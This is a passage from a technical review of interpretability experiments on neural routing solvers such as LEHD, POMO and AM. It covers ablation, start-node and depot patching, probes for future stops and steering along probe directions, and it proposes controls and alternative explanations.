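In a deeper part of a network, a component can also look unimportant because of self-repair, in which later components respond to the ablation and make up for part of it. In the names task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads contributed little in normal runs but partly compensated when the heads that usually supplied the name were ablated. Unlike redundancy alone, self-repair requires later components to change their output in response to the ablation.

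Self-repair can't explain the results for 31 and 97, because no layer comes after them to compensate. It could affect the results of ablations earlier in the model. After LEHD's first decoder layer, for example, there are five more layers, and each can use the other nodes' vectors to recompute some of what was removed.

To detect compensation by later layers, a researcher can measure the ablation's effect twice. The first run holds all later attention and feed-forward outputs at their clean values, which gives the component's direct effect on the logit gap. The second lets the later layers run normally, which gives the total effect. If the direct effect reduces A's lead by 2 points and the total effect reduces it by 0.5, the later layers have restored 1.5 points. Language models can also compensate through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and so amplifies whatever an ablation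 leaves behind. LEHD has no normalisation, so it cannot compensate this way.

### Removing the current node and the start node

Askari and colleagues ablated whole node vectors instead of single dimensions. Replacing the current node's encoder vector in LEHD with a mean over a reference set of instances lowered the probability of the original next node much more than replacing the start node's vector did.

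They conclude that LEHD picks its next stop mainly from the current node, and that the start node "may instead support higher-level guidance". The comparison supports the claim about the current node but doesn't by itself support the one about guidance, because the small effect could also mean that LEHD makes little use of the start node. To find out, they then replaced the start node's vector with that of another node.

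Some of the difference comes from the problem rather than the network. Even a perfect solver would need to know the vehicle's position to choose the next stop, while the position of the start node often makes no difference early in a tour. The asymmetry disappears towards the end. With two nodes $r_1$ and $r_2$ left, current node $c$ and start node $s$, going to $r_1$ first costs

$$[d(c,r_1) - d(c,r_2)] - [d(s,r_1) - d(s,r_2)]$$

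more than going to $r_2$ first. The two brackets have the same form, so $c$ and $s$ matter equally. If LEHD uses the start node as the problem requires, the two ablation effects should become more alike in the last few steps. A useful baseline would be to move the same node to the centre of the square, solve the rest of the tour exactly, and count how often the best next stop changes.

The centre is the natural comparison because the decoder may well treat the mean vector as a node near the middle, given that LEHD's encoder has a single attention layer. The ablation would then give the decoder a wrong position for the vehicle instead of removing its position. If so, the probability should fall most when the vehicle is near a corner and hardly at all when it is near the centre, which would be easy to check on the existing runs.

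The mean vector is also unusually short. If many vectors have equal length and an average cosine similarity of $c$, their mean has about $\sqrt{c}$ times that length. Given the similarities that Askari and colleagues measured in LEHD's encoder, the mean has about 44% of the normal length for the TSP and 72% for the CVRP, so part of the effect may come from feeding the decoder an abnormal vector. This applies to both roles, so it can't easily explain why the current node matters so much more. But it makes the absolute size of the drops hard to interpret or to compare between the TSP and the CVRP.

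For the CVRP, Askari and colleagues repeated the experiment with the depot in place of the start node. LEHD was again far more sensitive to losing the current node. Two details limit the parallel with the TSP. Ablating the encoder's vector removes the location but not the vehicle's load, which enters only in the decoder. The depot also has no demand, while nearly all the vectors in the average belong to customers with demand, so the ablated depot may resemble an ordinary customer with average demand.

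### Which study was the first causal one?

Askari and colleagues describe earlier interpretability work on NCO solvers as "exclusively correlational" and their own as the first causal account. This is wrong about Zhang and colleagues, who intervened by zeroing two dimensions in a running network, measured the resulting tours, and reported the experiment with its controls. Askari and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues with identifying two important dimensions, but they attribute the finding to the probe's weights and leave out the ablation.

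Askari and colleagues also make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that no earlier study had linked a specific representation to a specific routing decision. Zhang and colleagues measured only the length of complete tours, and they intervened at the last point before the score, where an effect reveals little about how the network reached its choice. They also used ablation to check their probes, not to trace a mechanism. It seems fair to credit Zhang and colleagues with the earlier causal test, and Askari and colleagues with being the first of the two to use such tests to explain individual decisions.

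### When ablation and patching disagree

Ablation and patching can single out different layers of the same network. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example from outside routing. It studies TabPFN-2.5, a network that receives a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row. The network has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between columns. In the paper's simpler dataset, each row has three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the label is $a \cdot b + c$.

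For patching, they shifted some of the inputs and then restored one head's clean output at a time. For ablation, they removed one head's output from a normal run. The table gives the largest effect of each head and the layer where it occurred, counting layers from 0 and measuring effects in standard deviations:

| Head | Largest patching effect | Largest ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
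| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

The two methods agree on the layer for heads 0 and 1 but differ by six layers for head 2. Patching alone would suggest that the three heads are about equally important, but under ablation, head 2 at layer 0 stands out by a factor of about five. This peak was almost unchanged (0.078) when Gupta and colleagues used 64 samples instead of 512.

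Head 2 is reported to be most necessary at layer 0, while restoring it is reported to help most at layer 6. The difference makes sense because patching only transfers what differs between the clean and shifted runs. If head 2 at layer 0 does something that both runs need and the shift leaves intact, such as distinguishing the columns, removing it does harm but restoring its clean output changes little. LEHD could easily contain such a head. For example, a head that marks the current node would do the same job in any two instances, so its importance would show up under ablation but not patching.

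On a second dataset, where the label is the square of the sum of 50 numbers, head 2's largest ablation effect was about as strong (0.074) but occurred at layer 16. Restoring clean outputs for heads 1 and 2 in late layers moved the prediction further from the clean prediction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two synthetic datasets can't establish what these heads do in general. At layer 0, heads 0 and 2 concentrate their attention on very few columns, but ablating head 0 there has almost no effect, so a sharply focused attention pattern in a routing solver would not be evidence that the head is important.

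### Heads and layers in routing solvers

Of the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Askari and colleagues, one removes dimensions at the very end of LEHD's decoder and the other removes node vectors before the decoder begins. Neither ablates the middle of the network, and neither removes an attention head or a layer.

LEHD is small enough for a thorough test. It has seven attention layers with eight heads each, so there are 56 heads and 1,540 pairs of heads. Skipping a layer is also simple, because each one adds its results to the vectors it receives:

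$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathbf{h}_i, H), \qquad \mathbf{h}_i' = \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i + \mathrm{FF}(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i).$$

Here MHA is the layer's attention and FF its feed-forward network. Setting both added terms to zero passes every vector on unchanged.

The first decoder layer would be a good place to start. Zhang and colleagues could read each candidate's distance from the current node almost perfectly after that layer, so skipping it would test whether later layers depend on getting distances that early. A large effect would not show that distance was the reason, because the layer may compute other things as well. A small effect would also be ambiguous, because the next layer also compares every candidate with the current node and might recompute the distances. Probing for distance after each remaining layer of the ablated network would show whether it had.

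## Activation patching: replacing the start node's representation

Averaging the start node's vector had little effect, which left open whether and how LEHD uses that node. In a second intervention, Askari and colleagues therefore gave the decoder the vector of a real node in a different place. If the start node guides the route, the route should head for that other place.

### Three kinds of donor

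Let $S$ be the start node, $C$ the current node and $d$ a donor that the tour has already visited. The patch overwrites the start node's encoder vector with the donor's before the decoder runs, $\mathbf{h}_S \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_d$. Write $\mathbf{s}$ for the line from the current node to the start node and $\mathbf{v}$ for the line from the current node to the donor. Askari and colleagues chose donors by the angle between these two lines and the ratio of their lengths:

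$$\theta_d = \arccos\frac{\mathbf{s}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}, \qquad r_d = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{\|\mathbf{s}\|}.$$

A donor with $\theta_d = 0°$ lies in the same direction as the start node, and one with $r_d = 1$ is equally far away. The table gives the limits for the three donor conditions, with an example of each for a vehicle at (0.5, 0.5) and a start node at (0.9, 0.5):

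| Condition | Angle | Distance ratio | Example donor | Its distance from the start node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum angle | Largest available | Any | (0.2, 0.5): 180°, ratio 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Maximum angle, similar distance | Largest available | 0.80 to 1.20 | (0.5, 0.15): 90°, ratio 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Similar angle, different distance | At most 15° | At most 0.70 or at least 1.30 | (0.7, 0.5): 0°, ratio 0.50 | 0.20 |

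At each step, Askari and colleagues measured how much the patch lowered the probability of the original next node. In LEHD, donors at the maximum angle had the largest effect, those at the maximum angle and a similar distance had the second largest, and those at a similar angle had the smallest. They conclude that the effect depends more on the donor's direction than on its distance. In POMO, the effect stayed close to zero and was nearly the same for all three kinds of donor.

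### Reversed routes

They then let the patched solver finish the tour and compared the order of the remaining nodes with the original order. These are the similarities for 100-node TSP instances:

| Angle | LEHD, forward | POMO, forward | LEHD, reverse | POMO, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 0.769 | 0.963 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 30°–60° | 0.684 | 0.963 | 0.226 | 0.033 |
| 60°–90° | 0.612 | 0.965 | 0.302 | 0.036 |
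| 90°–120° | 0.516 | 0.966 | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| 120°–150° | 0.428 | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.042 |
| 150°–180° | 0.391 | 0.963 | 0.544 | 0.052 |

LEHD becomes more likely to visit the remaining nodes in reverse order as the donor moves to the opposite side of the vehicle. Askari and colleagues show one tour with a donor at nearly 180°, in which the rest of the route reverses and approaches the donor at the end. POMO's visiting order hardly changes at any angle.

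For LEHD, the forward and reverse similarities add up to between 0.91 and 0.94 in every row, compared with about 0.6 for two unrelated orders of 25 nodes. The patched routes therefore consist mostly of long stretches in either the original or the opposite order, which is strong evidence that the patch redirects LEHD instead of merely damaging it. Some routes may reverse completely while others stay the same, or most routes may reverse in part. Distinguishing these cases would require a histogram of the individual similarities, not just their averages.

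### A different destination

The following analysis of these results is not from Askari and colleagues. LEHD's encoder produces the same vectors whichever node the tour began with, and of the visited nodes, its decoder receives only the start and current ones. Replacing the start node's vector with $d$'s therefore gives the decoder the same input as a tour that began at $d$, passed through $S$ and the other visited nodes, and arrived at $C$. The scores in the two cases must be identical, so comparing them is also a way to check the code.

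This makes the patch unusually clean, because the decoder receives the kind of problem Luo and colleagues trained LEHD to solve: finding a path from $C$ through the available nodes to $d$.

The experiment is therefore more about LEHD's behaviour than its internal representations. One could get the same result by forcing a tour that starts at $d$ and visits the same nodes, without changing any activations. The experiment shows that LEHD uses the start node as its destination, as any good TSP solver must, but not how the network represents that destination.

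The patched vector can't contain the direction from the vehicle to the start node, because the encoder runs before the vehicle has a position. It can contain the start node's position and some information about its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues' probing results are consistent with this. A probe with product terms recovered the distance between two nodes from LEHD's encoder vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.97 on 100-node instances, but it distinguished the optimal next node from the greedy one with an AUC of only 0.66. If LEHD uses direction, its decoder has to compute it from the vectors of $S$ and $C$.

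### Direction or position?

The three donor conditions differ in more than angle and distance from the vehicle. If the start node is at distance $R$ from the vehicle, the donor's distance from the start node is

$$\|x_d - x_S\| = R\sqrt{1 + r_d^2 - 2r_d\cos\theta_d}.$$

A donor in the same direction as the start node with $r_d = 1.3$ moves the destination by $0.3R$. A donor at the same distance from the vehicle as the start node moves it just as far if its direction differs by only 17°, and by $2R$ if its direction differs by 180°. In the example table, Askari and colleagues' effects are larger for donors farther from the start node. LEHD may therefore respond to how far the destination moves rather than to direction itself.

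Even an exact solver might respond more to the start node's direction than to its distance. Suppose the vehicle is at (0.5, 0.5) with two nodes left to visit, at (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5), before it returns to the start node. If the start node is at (0.9, 0.5), the remaining path has length 0.6 if the vehicle goes left first and 0.8 if it goes right first, so left is better. Moving the start node to (0.7, 0.5) halves its distance from the vehicle but keeps its direction, and left is still better by 0.2. If the start node is at (0.1, 0.5), right is better. Across these three cases, the solver would appear to use direction and ignore distance, although it only compares path lengths.

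More generally, when the start node is far away compared with the gap between two candidates $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$d(S, r_1) - d(S, r_2) \approx \mathbf{u}^{\mathsf T}(x_{r_2} - x_{r_1}),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the unit vector pointing towards the start node. The distance to the start node cancels out, and only its direction remains. The missing control is therefore an exact solver. One could apply the same donor swaps to it, and see whether its choices change in the same order across the three conditions.

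The angle also varies with the stage of the tour. Early on, the visited nodes may all lie in roughly the same direction from the vehicle, so even the widest available angle is small. Late in the tour, a donor on the opposite side is nearly always available. Askari and colleagues' results for AM with maximum-angle donors include no cases below 30° after step 45. If they selected LEHD's donors in the same way, the first rows of the table come mostly from early steps and the last rows from all stages.

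POMO's reverse similarities also suggest that fewer nodes remain in the wide-angle states. If the order of $m$ nodes doesn't change, reverse similarity is $1/m$. POMO's order is nearly unchanged, so a value of 0.030 would correspond to about 33 remaining nodes and 0.052 to about 19.

The stage of the tour alone can't explain LEHD's reversals, because two random orders of 19 to 33 nodes have a similarity of roughly 0.25 to 0.3, far below 0.544. But the destination affects the best next choice more when few nodes remain, so part of the trend across angles may be a trend across steps. Comparing angles within narrow ranges of steps would show how large that part is.

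POMO's curves are flat even though its decoder also receives the start node's vector. This may be because POMO learned from its own tours, which sweep clockwise. The vehicle gets back to the start by continuing the sweep, so the start node's position adds little to what the current node and the mask already provide. LEHD's training paths could end in any direction, so its decoder had to use the destination. POMO's scores may still respond slightly to the patch, because small changes in the scores don't show up in a near-certain probability or a greedy route. Askari and colleagues measured the logit gap in other experiments but don't report it for this one.

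### AM and the choice of the first node

AM has almost the same network as POMO but is much more sensitive to the patch. Askari and colleagues tested AM in two settings. In the first, it chose its own start node, as Kool and colleagues trained it to do. In the second, every tour had to start at node 0, whose position is random because the nodes of a uniform instance are in no particular order. Patching lowered the probability of the original next node much less in the second setting.

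The table gives the order similarities for maximum-angle donors, with steps 20–45 as "early" and steps 46–99 as "late":

| Angle | Own start, early: forward / reverse | Forced start, early: forward / reverse | Own start, late: forward / reverse | Forced start, late: forward / reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 0.626 / 0.159 | 0.680 / 0.137 | – | – |
| 30°–60° | 0.564 / 0.183 | 0.583 / 0.172 | 0.782 / 0.138 | 0.748 / 0.145 |
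| 60°–90° | 0.464 / 0.215 | 0.522 / 0.191 | 0.726 / 0.159 | 0.711 / 0.163 |
| 90°–120° | 0.369 / 0.250 | 0.484 / 0.204 | 0.680 / 0.180 | 0.689 / 0.175 |
| 120°–150° | 0.351 / 0.263 | 0.435 / 0.221 | 0.708 / 0.176 | 0.688 / 0.178 |
| 150°–180° | 0.380 / 0.261 | 0.437 / 0.227 | 0.760 / 0.172 | 0.685 / 0.182 |

In the early steps, the patch changes the order more when AM itself has chosen the start node. In the late steps, the difference is small and changes sign. Askari and colleagues suggest that choosing the start node makes that node's vector more influential later. They also point out that the two settings produce different tours.

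Unlike LEHD, AM doesn't reverse direction. Its reverse similarity stays close to 0.2 even at the widest angles, which is about the similarity between two random orders when 55 to 80 nodes are left, as in the early steps. The patch seems to scramble AM's route without redirecting it towards the donor.

AM's training may explain this. Kwon and colleagues argue that a network that chooses its own first node learns to favour particular starting points, so they designed POMO to start from every node. If AM nearly always starts from similar places, its decoder has been trained on only a narrow range of start vectors, and a vector from elsewhere may disrupt it. A forced start already gives the decoder an unfamiliar vector, so replacing it with another would do less additional harm. AM's sensitivity would then be due more to unfamiliar input than to guidance by the start node.

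If this explanation is right, AM's chosen start nodes should cluster in one part of the square, and donors from that part should do less harm than other donors at the same angle. If AM instead uses the start node as a destination, its patched routes should end near the donor wherever the donor is.

Askari and colleagues suggest that AM and LEHD also rely on the start node at different times, AM mostly in the early and middle parts of the tour and LEHD more towards the end. The destination matters more and more as the tour closes, which fits LEHD's pattern but not AM's. This mismatch is another reason to doubt that the start vector acts as a destination in AM.

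### Depot patches in the CVRP

For the CVRP, Askari and colleagues replaced the depot's vector instead, again with maximum-angle donors. On 500-customer instances, the order similarities were:

| Angle | LEHD, forward | POMO, forward | LEHD, reverse | POMO, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 0.496 | 0.168 | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| 30°–60° | 0.318 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.065 |
| 60°–90° | 0.221 | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
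| 90°–120° | 0.155 | 0.080 | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| 120°–150° | 0.117 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| 150°–180° | 0.115 | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.118 |

LEHD's forward similarity falls with the angle, as in the TSP, but its reverse similarity doesn't rise. Askari and colleagues explain that the patch often sends the vehicle to a different cluster of customers, and that LEHD has to account for capacity as well as the way back. A change of cluster limits what the measure can show, because a reversal can only appear among customers that the clean and patched routes share. With a capacity of 100 and an average demand of 5, a route serves about 20 customers. If the comparison covers the rest of one route and ten customers remain, a single shared customer gives a similarity of 0.1 in both directions. At wide angles, LEHD's two values are both close to 0.11, so the two routes may have hardly any customers in common.

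The depot patch changes POMO's routes drastically, even when the donor lies in nearly the same direction as the depot. At angles below 30°, POMO's forward similarity is only 0.168, compared with 0.496 for LEHD. Although POMO's forward similarity in the TSP was 0.96 at every angle, the depot results are evidence against it being insensitive to the patched vector. With the depot patch, its forward similarity varies by a factor of two across the angles and is lowest for donors to the side, but all the values are so low that the pattern is hard to interpret.

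The main reason is probably that POMO's depot, like AM's, is a candidate during each route and then the current node when the next route starts. If the patch is still in place after the vehicle returns to the depot, the decoder receives the donor's vector as the vehicle's position and may begin the next route near the donor. In LEHD, the depot never becomes the current node during a rollout, because the model chooses the next customer and whether to go through the depot in a single step.

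Patching only one of these paths would test this explanation. Li and Janson distinguish patching a component, which changes its value for everything that uses it, from patching an edge, which changes the value for only one user. In POMO, a researcher could replace the depot's vector only in the final comparison, which directly changes the score for returning. The researcher could also replace it only in the context, which changes the choice of the first customer on each new route. If the context patch accounts for most of the disruption, the low similarities reflect wrong starting positions and don't show whether POMO uses the direction of the depot while a vehicle is en route.

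The donor also gives the depot a false demand, because every donor is a customer and the depot's own demand is zero. Unlike patching the start node in the TSP, patching the depot therefore doesn't create a valid alternative state. A better donor would be the depot's vector from a copy of the instance where the depot has moved but the route so far is the same.

Instance size may also matter. On uniform 500-customer instances, POMO's optimality gap is 40.03% and LEHD's is 3.31%, so POMO may be so far outside its training range that any disturbance changes its routes. With 100 customers, POMO's gap is 2.98% and LEHD's is 4.18%, so repeating the depot patches at that size would compare the models where both perform well. Replacing the depot's vector with that of an adjacent customer would also show how much of the effect comes from the customer's position and how much from the false demand.

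### Separating the explanations

To find out whether LEHD relies on direction alone, one needs states in which the right choice depends on the start node's distance. Suppose the vehicle is at (0.1, 0.4) with two nodes left, P at (0.2, 0.4) and Q at (0.1, 0.7). The start node lies directly to the right of the vehicle, either nearby or far away:

| Start node | Length with P first | Length with Q first | Better choice |
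|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.777 | 0.716 | Q |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1.271 | 1.316 | P |

The start node's direction is the same in both rows, so a solver that used only direction would make the same choice twice, while one that used the node's position would switch from Q to P. The problem has four nodes, the smallest size on which Luo and colleagues trained LEHD. A researcher can generate thousands of variants with different positions and orientations.

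Experiments on longer routes need the exact solver as a control. For each donor, the solver would find the best path from the current node through the remaining nodes to the donor, and the first stop on that path could be compared with LEHD's choice after patching. If the two nearly always agree, LEHD's apparent preference for direction comes from the problem. If LEHD often changes its choice after a turn even though the best next stop stays the same, that would be evidence that LEHD has its own directional rule. Donors should come in pairs from the same step, both equally far from the start node, with one reached by a turn and the other by a change in distance.

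Neither test shows where LEHD computes direction. Finding that out requires patching inside the decoder, where the start node's vector can combine with the vehicle's position. A researcher could run the same state twice, once with $S$ and once with $d$ as the start, and copy the start node's vector from one run to the other after each decoder layer in turn. The effect should fade at the depth where the candidates' vectors already contain the necessary information.

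The patch could also cover only part of the vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes many forms of patching as replacing a subspace, a set of directions within a vector. Probes on the start node's decoder vectors could identify one subspace for its angle from the vehicle and another for its distance. If swapping the angle subspace reversed the route, and swapping the distance subspace left it unchanged even where the best route depends on distance, that would be good evidence that this part of LEHD carries direction.

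## Steering: shifting representations of future nodes

The start node fixes where LEHD's route must end. Askari and colleagues also claim that LEHD plans part of the route there in advance, so its decoder already represents several later stops when it chooses the next one. They compare this to model predictive control, an engineering method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. To test whether LEHD uses a candidate's place in the upcoming route, they trained probes to find this problem feature in the decoder, then pushed candidates' vectors along the directions the probes had found.

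The idea came from LEHD's attention weights. The current node attends strongly to the next few nodes on the route, diffusely in the first decoder layer and more sharply in later ones. In a plot of LEHD's vectors for 128 instances of 50 nodes, the average vectors of the next six nodes also lie roughly in visiting order, most clearly in the middle layers. Both observations suggest that the vectors of future nodes are worth investigating, but neither shows that LEHD's choice of the next node depends on them.

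### Probing for the solver's own next moves

The probes rank the candidates. At step $t$, Askari and colleagues let the frozen solver finish its tour greedily and recorded the node it visited at step $t+h$, where $h$ is the horizon and $h=1$ is the next stop. They then took each candidate's vector $\mathbf{r}_{t,i}$ from one layer and gave it a score,

$$s_{t,i} = W_h\,\mathbf{r}_{t,i} + b_h,$$

training $W_h$ and $b_h$ so that the node visited $h$ steps later would score highest. Every layer and horizon has its own probe. Since $b_h$ is the same for all candidates, it has no influence on the ranking, and everything the probe learns about the future is in the direction $W_h$. The labels come from the solver's own route. This differs from the myopia probe of Zhang and colleagues, whose labels came from the optimal tour.

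The table gives the share of states in which the probe on LEHD's fifth decoder layer (of six) ranked the right node first. The "not nearest" rows cover only states in which LEHD's next stop is not the nearest unvisited node:

| States | $h=1$ | $h=2$ | $h=3$ | $h=4$ | $h=5$ | $h=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes, all | 95.6% | 86.5% | 60.5% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 17.2% |
| 50 nodes, not nearest | 85.4% | 70.5% | 40.2% | 30.6% | 19.6% | 16.0% |
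| 100 nodes, all | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| 100 nodes, not nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| 500 nodes, all | 94.5% | 77.7% | 43.6% | 28.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 500 nodes, not nearest | 78.2% | 56.2% | 30.3% | 22.5% | 17.4% | 13.7% |

Random guessing at horizon 6 would be right about 3% of the time on 100 nodes, averaged over the tour. So there is some signal at every horizon, but it is strong only for the next two or three stops.

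In the last layer, the probe for horizon 1 reaches 99.9% on 100 nodes. This result is not very informative, because LEHD computes its scores from that layer with a linear readout, and the probe only has to learn the same readout. For horizons 2 and 3, probes on the last layer do slightly worse than probes on the fifth (82.4% and 50.4%), which makes sense if the last layer mostly prepares the score for the immediate choice.

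The candidate vectors in AM and POMO don't change from step to step, so Askari and colleagues probed the elementwise product of the decoder's context with each candidate's encoder vector or key. Accuracy was again nearly perfect at horizon 1 but fell sharply at longer horizons, especially on larger instances. LEHD kept its advantage up to horizons 4 or 5. Askari and colleagues conclude that information about later stops is either absent from AM and POMO or heavily obscured.

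"Obscured" is the safer of the two. Under greedy decoding, the current state determines the rest of the route, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from anything that contains the coordinates and the visited set. The probe on LEHD also has an advantage because it reads a vector that five or six decoder layers have computed for that candidate in that state. The comparison shows that a linear probe can read the next stops much more easily from LEHD than from the other two models, but this is as much evidence about the decoders' sizes as about planning.

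### Is it only the nearest node?

A probe could score well by picking nearby nodes, since solvers usually visit these soon, so Askari and colleagues checked the states in which LEHD passes over the nearest node. On 100 nodes, accuracy at horizon 2 falls from 86.0% to 68.4% in these states, which is still far too high for a probe that merely picks LEHD's next stop by nearness. These states make up at most about 27% of the total, because the fifth-layer probe errs in 4.4% of all states at horizon 1 and in 16.6% of these.

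The check does not rule out a closely related shortcut, though. If LEHD skips the nearest node, it often has to visit that node soon afterwards or make a long detour back to it later. "The nearest node" may therefore be a good guess for horizon 2 in the very states that the check selects. Two baselines that need no training would help test this. One picks the candidate with LEHD's second-highest score, and the other picks the unvisited node nearest to LEHD's next stop. If either came close to 68%, the probe would add little to what a person could work out from the next stop and a map.

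### From a probe direction to a push

To find out whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues followed their probe with an intervention, as in earlier studies of chess and Sokoban networks.

Let $a$ and $a'$ be the most probable and second most probable next nodes. The researchers first force the solver to go to $a'$ and let it continue greedily, which gives the route it would have taken: $a'$, then $\pi'_{t+2}$, $\pi'_{t+3}$ and so on. They then go back to the original state and run the decoder again without forcing anything. During this run they change the vectors of the nodes at horizons 2 to 5 on the alternative route, each along the direction of the probe for its own horizon:

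$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\,\frac{W_h^{\mathsf T}}{\|W_h\|^2}.$$

The squared length in the denominator gives $\alpha$ a simple meaning. Putting the new vector into the probe yields

$$W_h\tilde{\mathbf{r}} + b_h = (W_h\mathbf{r} + b_h) + \alpha\,\frac{W_h W_h^{\mathsf T}}{\|W_h\|^2} = s + \alpha,$$

so a push of strength 5 raises the node's probe score by exactly 5 points. According to the probe, this multiplies the node's odds against any unsteered candidate by $e^5$, or about 148. No shorter push could achieve the same, because any part of it at right angles to $W_h$ would leave the probe score alone.

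The researchers leave the vectors of $a$ and $a'$ untouched and measure the change in the logit gap between them, $\Delta G$, which is positive if the logit of $a'$ rises relative to that of $a$. They predict that making the nodes after $a'$ look more like upcoming stops will make the solver more likely to choose $a'$.

LEHD's linear readout limits where such a push can work. In Luo and colleagues' design, changing a later node's vector after layer 6 can't affect the scores of $a$ or $a'$. Changing it after layer 5 can, because $a$ and $a'$ still receive information from the other nodes through the attention in layer 6. If the steered layers are the two that Askari and colleagues probed, the whole effect passes through that attention step.

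### What the push does

On 100-node TSP instances, steering at strength 5 moved LEHD's preference towards $a'$. Steering in random directions of the same length, or shifting the representations of nodes much further along the route, left the decision unchanged. Askari and colleagues take this as causal evidence that LEHD relies on an encoded look-ahead route, with a limited horizon that matches the range of the probes. They plot the average change in the gap, which does not show how often the solver switched to $a'$.

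The probes needed changes for the CVRP, where a route ends when the vehicle returns to the depot. Askari and colleagues ranked all unvisited customers, including those whose demand no longer fitted in the vehicle, and left out any horizon that crossed a return to the depot. Probes on LEHD again predicted the next few customers well, while those on AM and POMO lost most of their accuracy beyond the first. To steer the model, they forced it to choose the second-best customer, took the next customers on the same vehicle's route, and shifted those customers' vectors. On 100-customer instances, the gap again moved towards the second choice, by more on average than with either control.

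That result is a little weaker than the one for the TSP, since the controls may also have had an effect, even if it was smaller on average. It also covers only roughly the first half of each route, when there is plenty of capacity left, because a full vehicle serves about ten customers at this size and the target has to be five stops ahead.

The results for horizons 4 and 5 are somewhat doubtful in both problems. For the TSP, the probes for these horizons identify the right node only about 33% and 22% of the time, so their directions may mostly represent another property that later stops share, such as being fairly near. Askari and colleagues steer all four nodes at once, so the whole effect could come from horizon 2. Steering one horizon at a time would show how far ahead the influence reaches.

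The two routes can also share nodes. Suppose the solver would normally visit 1-2-3-4-5, but visits 2-1-3-4-5 when forced to start with 2. Nodes 3, 4 and 5 are then at the same horizons on both routes, and the experiment does not steer node 1, the original first choice. Steering 3, 4 and 5 strengthens the future of both options equally. Only nodes whose positions differ between the routes can favour one option over the other as part of a plan, so a study should report how many steered nodes meet this condition and whether the effect comes from them.

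### Harder controls for the direction

A random direction in 128 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to $W_h$, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. A random push as long as the steering push at strength 5 therefore typically changes the probe score by less than half a point. This control rules out the length of the push as the explanation, but it does not test whether the direction represents "visited in two steps" or some broader property.

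Studies of language models have tried stricter comparisons. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with fully random directions, random directions within the eight principal components of the activations, and directions built from the same pairs of examples with each pair's sign flipped at random. The last family keeps most of the original construction, but its directions can overlap with the one being tested, so researchers have to measure the overlap. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses differences between two activations, either real ones or random ones with realistic means and covariances. These differences follow directions in which the network's activations normally vary, which fully random directions mostly don't.

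*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition, which steers a language model along the average difference between its activations for two kinds of example. It compares the resulting directions with three controls: one of the same length, one computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and one that disrupts the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. Across 109 settings, the real directions had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero. The paper warns that this specificity doesn't make the direction a unique mechanistic representation of the behaviour.

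All of these carry over to routing fairly easily. For shuffled labels, one would train the probe on "future" nodes chosen at random from each state's candidates. For realistic variation, one could shift a node's representation along the difference between two real candidates' vectors, scaled to the same length.

For comparison, a researcher working on routing could also push the same nodes along a direction that predicts nearness to the current node, or along the direction of the probe for horizon 1. If either changed the gap as much, the effect would not depend on when the solver expects to visit the node. To test the order directly, the researcher could push the node at horizon 2 along the direction for horizon 5, and vice versa. This swap should weaken the influence of an ordered plan but not that of a general signal of attractiveness.

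### What the disturbance measures can rule out

A push may also change the decision simply because it produces a vector that LEHD never computes on its own. To assess this, Askari and colleagues measured the steered vector's length relative to the original's, the cosine similarity between the two vectors, and the push's length as a fraction of the original's.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Length ratio | Cosine similarity | Relative push |
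|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 |

These amount to two measurements rather than three. If $\rho$ is the relative push and $\varphi$ the angle between the push and the original vector, then

$$\text{length ratio} = \sqrt{1 + 2\rho\cos\varphi + \rho^2}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{1 + \rho\cos\varphi}{\text{length ratio}}.$$

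At strength 5, the first and last columns give an angle of about 83°, so the push is nearly perpendicular to the vector. The second formula then gives a similarity of 0.97, matching the table.

At the strength used in the main experiment, the push didn't grossly distort the vectors. It didn't flip them or make them enormously long, and their similarity to the originals was 0.97, far above the 0.37 between different random candidates at LEHD's fifth decoder layer. At strength 10, where the push is half as long as the vector itself, the evidence against gross distortion is weaker.

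But they don't guarantee that LEHD would ordinarily produce the steered vectors. Suppose a candidate's vector has length 20 and one of its dimensions stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in every ordinary state. Adding 5 to that dimension gives a relative push of 0.25 and a cosine similarity of 0.97, much as in the table, but the new value is about 50 times larger than any LEHD would produce. A later layer could react to it in a way it never does during ordinary routing.

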